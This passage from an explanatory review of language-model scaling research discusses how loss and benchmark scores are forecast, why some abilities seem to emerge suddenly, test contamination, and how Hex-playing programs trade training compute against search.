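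An error of 0.01 is not unusually large. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) used 30 small language models with various widths and numbers of layers. Larger models nearly always did better, but among the narrowest, a model with 10 layers ended with a loss of 3.36, higher than the 3.31 of a model with 8 layers.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. Their forecasts were generally most accurate when they used models similar in size to the target. Using more models also helps, because models that differ only in their random starting values can end with noticeably different losses. Several small models were therefore sometimes more useful than a single large one. Including losses from partway through training also improved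 the fit. This seems to conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues' view that using such losses caused Kaplan's error, but the practice may be safer for forecasting the loss of one training recipe than for choosing a model size.

### Attaching probabilities to a curve

When a prediction is a single number, readers can't tell how large a miss would be surprising. Schram and colleagues tried to address this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces a range of plausible curves instead of a single best one. They used it to predict the training curves of some of their models from those of the others, relying on the fact that networks of similar shape learn in similar ways. They repeated this many times, fitted a scaling law to each set of real and predicted curves, and averaged the results. The method can also identify which model to train next to reduce the uncertainty most.

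Probabilities of this kind cover only outcomes the formula allows. Schram and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor, between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Omitting the floor may matter little within that range, but in a long extrapolation it would make every curve wrong in the same direction. The forecasts could then fall within a narrow range and still miss the true value. To reflect the full uncertainty, they would have to include curves with different floors, and perhaps curves that bend.

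### Selective reporting

Researchers make many choices before they fit a curve, such as which runs to leave out as failures and which range of compute to use. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. They surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, of which 45 described their results with a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce their results, and a reader can't tell how many other curves the researchers tried.

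Publishing the forecast first removes much of this freedom, but the test can still be circular. If developers tune a model until it reaches the expected line, or discard every disappointing run as faulty, almost no result can count against the law.

### What would be a fair test?

People who believe that loss is predictable should say before a training run which faults would invalidate it. They should publish a range as well as a single number, name the text on which they will measure the loss, and keep the training recipe fixed until the run ends. If they want to improve the model during the run, they can publish a new forecast with each change. They should report every forecast, including the ones that turn out wrong.

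Sceptics should accept a success such as Delphi's as evidence about pretraining loss for that recipe and range of compute. The objection that a lower loss may not bring useful abilities or repay its cost doesn't weaken this evidence, because it concerns different claims. Sceptics who expect the curve to flatten should say where, so that the same run can test both predictions.

The run must also be large enough to tell the predictions apart. In the example with three small runs, the highest and lowest forecasts that include a floor differ by only 0.05 at ten times the compute, but by more than twice that at ten thousand times. A difference of 0.05 is no larger than the gap between Schram and colleagues' 8-layer and 10-layer models, where the larger model did worse.

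## Why do some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly?

An accurate forecast of loss does not let a developer predict when a model will begin to add large numbers correctly or pass an exam. Many such abilities seem to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic collected early examples in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit addition problems, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. On MMLU's exam questions, where guessing earns 25%, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

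Loss is an average over a huge range of text, so one narrow ability can change a lot without noticeably affecting it. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than from one seasonal average to the next.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed the training compute at which models first did clearly better than chance:

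| Test | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| MMLU | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Word in Context | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed it, OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, passed without the changes they had suggested.

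Better training text can lower these thresholds. They are also imprecise because GPT-3 had no model between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions, which differed about thirteenfold in compute. The rise from 8% to 80% on addition could therefore have been a steep climb rather than a sudden jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that nobody deliberately trained a model to have. Such an ability may well improve smoothly.

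### Scores without partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^L. For ten tokens, this gives:

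| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts the average number of errors from five to two but raises the score by only 11 percentage points. The score rises by another 49 points when accuracy goes from 80% to 95%, which removes only one and a half more errors. Early progress is even harder to see on a short test. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

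Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

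Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model's top choice is correct. The jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

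### When only a perfect answer will do

For many tasks, though, a partly correct answer is of little use. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. People who use the model will then see a sudden improvement, even if edit distance falls smoothly.

A smooth measure could still help predict when whole answers will become reliable, but this gets harder as answers get longer. For a 1,000-token answer, 99% accuracy per token gives almost no chance of a perfect result, while 99.9% gives a 37% chance and 99.95% gives 61%. A forecaster would need to predict accuracy per token to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The errors would also have to be independent, which is doubtful if one mistake leads to others or the model can notice and correct it.

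Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained the sudden jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, put the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its account of Schaeffer's work. The heading goes well beyond the evidence, because finding a smooth curve after the fact is much easier than choosing the right measure and extrapolating it beforehand.

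The Brier score can also improve without any gain in knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it instead gives every option a 25% probability, its score falls to 0.75, although it has no more information about the answer.

### Ability plotted against loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss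 fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer on the two exams, and the threshold remained. Brier scores fell before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The choice of metric therefore doesn't explain every flat stretch. But performance improved gradually beyond the threshold, so these results are evidence of flat stretches more than of jumps.

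*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that had to recall a sequence of numbers from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly acquired each part of the skill at about the same loss.

Two models with the same average loss can still differ in ability, because they may be good at predicting different tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that a program forecast test scores better when it used the losses on individual tokens instead of their average.

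### Luck in training

*Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random starting points. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of correct answers.

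As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump. Another researcher using the same sizes and data could, with luck, get a nearly straight line. Models with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were, so there was also a real minimum size, though it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

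Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last layer 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of a version three times as large scored about 25% or more.

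Part of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

If large models behave like these small ones, a scaling curve can at best forecast the probability that a model will acquire an ability. A developer who can afford only one large training run could not tell from the curve whether that particular model will acquire it.

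### Many small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain smooth loss and sudden abilities together. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that the network either has one or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the kth skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the loss after n skills is roughly

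L − E ∝ n^(−α)

where E is again the irreducible loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss follows a power law in model size too.

For example, suppose the kth skill matters for a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens. The first skill matters for half of them, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth. Each token adds 1 to the total loss until the model learns the skill that token requires, and nothing afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the average reducible loss is 1/(n + 1).

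| Latest skill learned | Tokens that need it | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3rd | 1 in 12 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 9th | 1 in 90 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 99th | 1 in 9,900 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |

A test of the 99th skill alone would jump from complete failure to full marks while the reducible loss fell by only 1%.

Michaud and colleagues produced this behaviour in small networks. They trained the networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and generally learned the common ones first, but the overall loss followed a power law.

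Real language models fit the theory less well. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills. They concede that the underlying learning might instead be gradual, and that random variation between training runs could have caused the sharp drops. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The quantisation model shows that a smooth fall in total loss can consist of many sudden improvements, but it is still uncertain whether language models learn this way.

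### Tasks that get worse before they get better

On some tasks, larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected such tasks from the public and gave awards to eleven of them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested those eleven on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

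Their explanation is that each of these tasks contains a wrong task that a model may do instead of the right one. In one, the instructions are to treat numbers as text and not to calculate, and a question might ask for the first digit of 998 + 109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1. A small model can't do the sum and guesses, a medium-sized one does the sum, and a large enough one should follow the instructions. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and on this task PaLM kept getting worse with size.

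Even when performance recovered at large scale, the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Wei and Kim's team also found that a single worked example in the prompt made the four remaining curves level off or turn upwards. The shape of a curve therefore depends on how researchers ask the question. This fits Lu and colleagues' argument, discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that supposedly emergent abilities come largely from in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt) combined with memory and knowledge of language.

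### Sudden progress late in training

Abilities can also appear suddenly as a single model trains for longer. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues found that small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later, when the training loss had almost stopped falling, the networks suddenly began to solve new examples. Researchers call this grokking. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews one explanation, that continued training slowly pushes the network from memorised answers towards a simpler general rule.

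An ability that appears suddenly may have developed gradually inside the model. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) mentions work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a network that had learned a form of addition. They found that the parts responsible for the general solution had grown steadily before the test score rose. But they had to work out that solution before they could measure progress towards it, which makes the method hard to use for an ability that no model has yet.

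The delay also depends on the training method. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller, weaker network, then copied its embedding table into a larger one. The larger network learned to handle new examples without the delay.

Language models usually train on most of their text only about once, so they don't have a long period of repeated training on examples they have already memorised. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea of grokking to this setting by tracking which key phrases had already appeared in a model's training text. They found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena.

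### Did anyone predict which abilities would arrive?

Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's November 2026 objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's current test data, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky's point is that nobody could have predicted that ability from the loss curve.

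The best answer to him is that once one model has an ability, we can use its loss to predict when others will acquire it. Du and colleagues' results suggest that another model of the same design, trained on the same text, should acquire the ability at about the same loss, even if its size is different. This prediction can be tested. But it doesn't help with the first model to reach a new low in loss, and Du and colleagues themselves say that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability.

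Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate when a model would learn a skill if they could estimate how often that skill helps to predict the training text. They did not try this on a new ability of a large model, and it would be difficult for a skill such as proving theorems, which probably combines many others. Reinforcement learning also makes such estimates harder, because pretraining loss does not include its effects.

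Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds for specific new abilities. To answer it, someone would have to predict the loss at which a model will reach a particular score on a particular test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but his forecast doesn't specify a test or a score.

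## Can benchmark scores be predicted before a model is trained?

Developers want to forecast benchmark scores as well as loss, because a score is easier to relate to a model's usefulness. Some researchers predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, while others predict the score directly from compute.

### From compute to loss to score

In the two-stage method, researchers first use small models to forecast the loss of a planned large one. They then convert that loss into an expected test score, using a curve fitted to the small models' losses and scores. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

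The score curve is often a logistic function, which is S-shaped:

S = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

S is the score and L is the loss. The constant b is the score from guessing, a is the gap between b and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a four-option test has b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 2.00 and k = 20, and the loss forecast is about 1% (0.02) too high.

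| Actual loss | Actual score | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 2.10 | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 55.1% |
| 1.90 | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| 1.80 | 98.7% | 98.0% |

The same error in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by less than a point at either end of the curve and by more than seven points in the middle. Even an error of 0.2%, as in Marin's Delphi forecast, would shift the score by about 1.5 points in the middle.

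The score curve adds its own error. If all the small models have losses of 2.10 or more, their scores are close to chance, which makes k hard to estimate. A curve with k = 18 that gives the right score at a loss of 2.10 is only 0.3 points off at 2.20, so the researchers could easily choose it by mistake. At a loss of 2.00, it gives 58.8% instead of 62.5%. Adding the error in the loss lowers the forecast to 52.3%, about ten points too low.

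The method also works only if models with the same loss get about the same score. Du and colleagues found this among models trained on the same text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that results all fell on a single curve for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text.

The link between loss and benchmark scores is weaker when training differs in other ways. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that at the same loss, small models could outscore larger ones and the learning-rate schedule affected mathematics scores. For a varied group of reasoning models, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss and performance, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order.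 *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell with scale for models trained on chemical data, but their results varied widely from task to task.

### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss. They first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

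They then fit a power law to its logarithm, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each test:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test and one with ten times the compute scores 55%. Q, the score rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, is then 0.20 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. The corresponding values of −ln Q are 1.61 and 0.92, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.57. The next tenfold increase should bring −ln Q to 0.52, giving a Q of 0.59 and a score of 70%. Another tenfold increase would give 81%. Under this formula, gains shrink as the score approaches 100% and can also be small near chance.

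Krajewski and colleagues tested this in 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7.

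These forecasts are good over a short range of compute. The largest runs used roughly a five-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and all the models in the main experiment shared one training recipe and one mix of web text, code and mathematics. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They also fitted the formula without results less than five points above chance, which were too noisy. A developer therefore can't use the method on a test where small models score barely above chance.

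OpenAI extrapolated much further when it forecast GPT-4's coding performance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a successful prediction of the model's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute or less. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. This method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not manage to predict the pass rate on the full set. Performance on individual problems could also get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

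### Predictable in 39% of cases

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined 46 tests that Samir Gadre and colleagues had given to models of various sizes in 2024. They counted a test as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

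where y is the score and x is the loss on a validation text. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, met this standard. On some of the others, scores fell as the loss improved, or changed direction along the way. Others were too noisy or had no visible trend, and a further group stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on different text, could alter the result. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

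The details of a test also affected how predictable its scores were. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used more answer options, different prompts and a different model design. The other group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The 39% figure and Krajewski's results mostly measure different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the shapes of existing curves and did not forecast the scores of larger, held-out models. They counted a flat stretch followed by a steep climb as a failure, whereas Krajewski's formula can describe that shape once scores rise above chance. Krajewski and colleagues also studied twelve popular benchmarks under one consistent set-up, which made their formula more likely to work. But their formula always rises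 with compute, so it cannot describe tests on which scores fall or fluctuate. Forecasts can be accurate for well-behaved tests, but a forecaster still has to check that a new test is one of them.

Lourie and Cho have since shown more confidence in the loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they and their colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if the pretraining data stays fixed. They still say that forecasts of test scores are subject to the difficulties of forecasting loss and compound them.

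### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 chooses correctly if it gives each of three wrong answers 0.2, but not if it gives one of them 0.5.

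In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same question. The probabilities in each row add up to less than one because the model also gives some probability to text other than the listed options.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Right answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 40% | correct |
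| Medium | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 50% | correct |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily, from 3.2 to 2.1 to 1.2, but the medium model fails because its probability for one wrong answer has grown even faster. It might, for example, have learned a common misconception. A forecaster who had only the loss column would wrongly expect steady improvement.

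Schaeffer and colleagues followed this calculation step by step for five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability by the total probability of the available options, and it fell further when they scored each choice as simply right or wrong. The Brier score, which can make some abilities look less sudden, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong answers.

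Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve this. Shifting probability between wrong answers changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the effects on different questions may not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but that the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

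*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that average scores across tests are still easier to predict than scores on single tests. In its experiments, bits per byte, a measure similar to loss, also generally gave smoother curves than accuracy. Researchers can therefore make forecasts more reliable by predicting averages or bits per byte, but such forecasts are less useful to someone who needs a model to answer correctly on one particular test.

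### Grouping questions by difficulty

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance tried to predict full benchmark scores by treating easy and hard questions separately. A single curve for a mixed test is inaccurate because the average probability of a right answer differs from the probability implied by the average loss. If a model gives the right answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should get half of them right on average. But its average loss is 1.20, which implies a probability of e^(−1.20), or 0.30. For two questions of similar difficulty, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the same calculation gives 0.497, close to the true average of 0.5.

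They trained eight small models and had each one answer every question 100 times. Questions on which success rose with model size in a similar way went into the same group. For each group, they fitted

S = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the score from guessing, c limits the best possible score, and a and b control how the score rises with compute. They discarded groups without a usable trend and forecast the rest. Finally, they converted the forecast for these predictable questions into a score for the whole test, using a curve based on the results of existing models.

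For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average prediction error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. Predicting the loss first, then using it to predict the scores, gave an average error of 5.29 points on the same model. Predicting scores directly from compute did not always help, since three methods that did this missed by 3.10, 5.02 and 5.17 points.

The 1.55 figure probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping questions on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and two of the others gave average errors of 2.51 and 2.82 points. When they applied their groups to a mixture-of-experts model, a design the small models did not share, the average error doubled to 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11. The method also relies heavily on the final conversion for some tests, such as BBH, a collection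 of difficult reasoning tasks in which only about 53% of the questions were predictable.

### Forecasts that need a model to exist already

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training their own. Across eight standard benchmarks, one weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three together captured about 97%. Within each family of models, the main average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

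They then used the three averages to predict harder tasks, fitting their curves to 47 weaker models and testing them on 30 stronger ones. On a task of unscrambling words, the typical error was about 6 points, compared with 11 when they used training compute alone. Four months after publishing their formulas in May 2024, they tested them on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with good results.

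This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, but it doesn't show that scores can be predicted before a model is trained. To predict a model's score on a hard task, Ruan and colleagues need its scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. Their results show that abilities tend to rise together, which helps predict how a new model will do on an expensive test.

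The neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to forecast test scores also needs a partly trained model. It takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run, along with losses on individual tokens, and predicts accuracy for the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points. Logistic curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The network also produces a range meant to contain 80% of the results, and it contained 77.6%. A developer could use the network to decide whether to continue a run, but not to forecast the score before the first fifth is complete.

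### Does the relation last?

Developers keep changing their methods, so a relation between compute and scores may go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should score below. They fitted the curve to models from one period of a few months and tested it on models from the next.

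On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected. At 13 billion parameters, the boundary on these problems rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Both comparisons hold model size fixed but not compute, and newer models of the same size may have trained on more text.

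Staying within two points is a weak test by itself, because a boundary far above every model would have 100% of them below it and still pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises misplaced boundaries. On average, the error on newer models was about a fifth lower than for a flat line that ignored compute, a moderate improvement. They checked newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered, so the result concerns stability over time, not forecasts for larger models.

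The boundary describes the scores developers have achieved with a given amount of compute after fine-tuning and other later training. It is a less reliable guide to any one model's score. Among models that had received only pretraining, those trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less.

### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Test questions sometimes leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. This can make scores look more regular than the abilities behind them. Suppose four models of increasing size would score 30%, 50%, 40% and 60% without contamination, but each has memorised the answers to half of the questions. If their accuracy on the other half is unchanged, they score 65%, 75%, 70% and 80%. The drop between the second and third models shrinks from ten points to five. A forecaster's errors also halve, even though the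 forecaster is no better at predicting the ability.

Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble a test without copying its questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make scores appear more predictable. One likely reason is that models trained on a test's format start to score above chance at a smaller size, so the curve has fewer flat stretches. If newer models have had more of this training as well as more compute, a curve fitted to models from several years will overstate the effect of compute. The curve may then predict scores well on familiar benchmarks but fail on a test that developers haven't trained models for.

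Researchers can look for leaks by comparing training tasks with test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Outsiders usually cannot do this for commercial models because they don't have the training data.

Zhang and colleagues instead looked for contamination in the scores. They checked whether models released after the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, did better on those questions than their results on an older test, MATH-500, would suggest. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This comparison could also miss contamination that raised both scores, since every model came out after MATH-500.

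A language model that forecasts benchmark scores can benefit from information in its training data. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) had Anthropic's Claude estimate how accurately other AI systems would answer test questions. When the systems and benchmarks predated the cutoff of Claude's training data, its estimate was about as accurate as one based on four to eight graded answers. On eight benchmarks released after that cutoff, Claude's rankings without sample questions were little better than ordering the systems by release date.

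## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning bring regular returns?

Most of the forecasts so far concern pretraining, but developers can also use compute afterwards. They can train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at tasks. They can also let the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it attempt the same problem many times and pick the best attempt. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, which a developer pays for once, while longer reasoning and extra attempts add to inference compute, which somebody pays for at every use.

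### Learning and search in board games

Board games gave researchers an early way to compare computing power used in training with computing power used during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained his programs with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network then trains on the resulting games.

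Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and recorded the best rating at each level of training compute. It was flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. While the rating is rising, doubling the compute adds 150 points, which gives an expected score of 70% against a program with half the compute. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and points out that a lottery would produce the same figure. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time.

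The slope was the same on every board. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Curves fitted to results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when a network learned some key insight, but he found no jumps. He thought this might be peculiar to Hex.

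He also varied how many positions the programs searched before each move, from 1 to 512. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times the compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. He had expected that adding search would take much less compute than adding training for the same gain in strength. He thinks the exchange is nearly equal because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A program that will play only a few games may therefore be better off with more search, and one that will play millions with more training.

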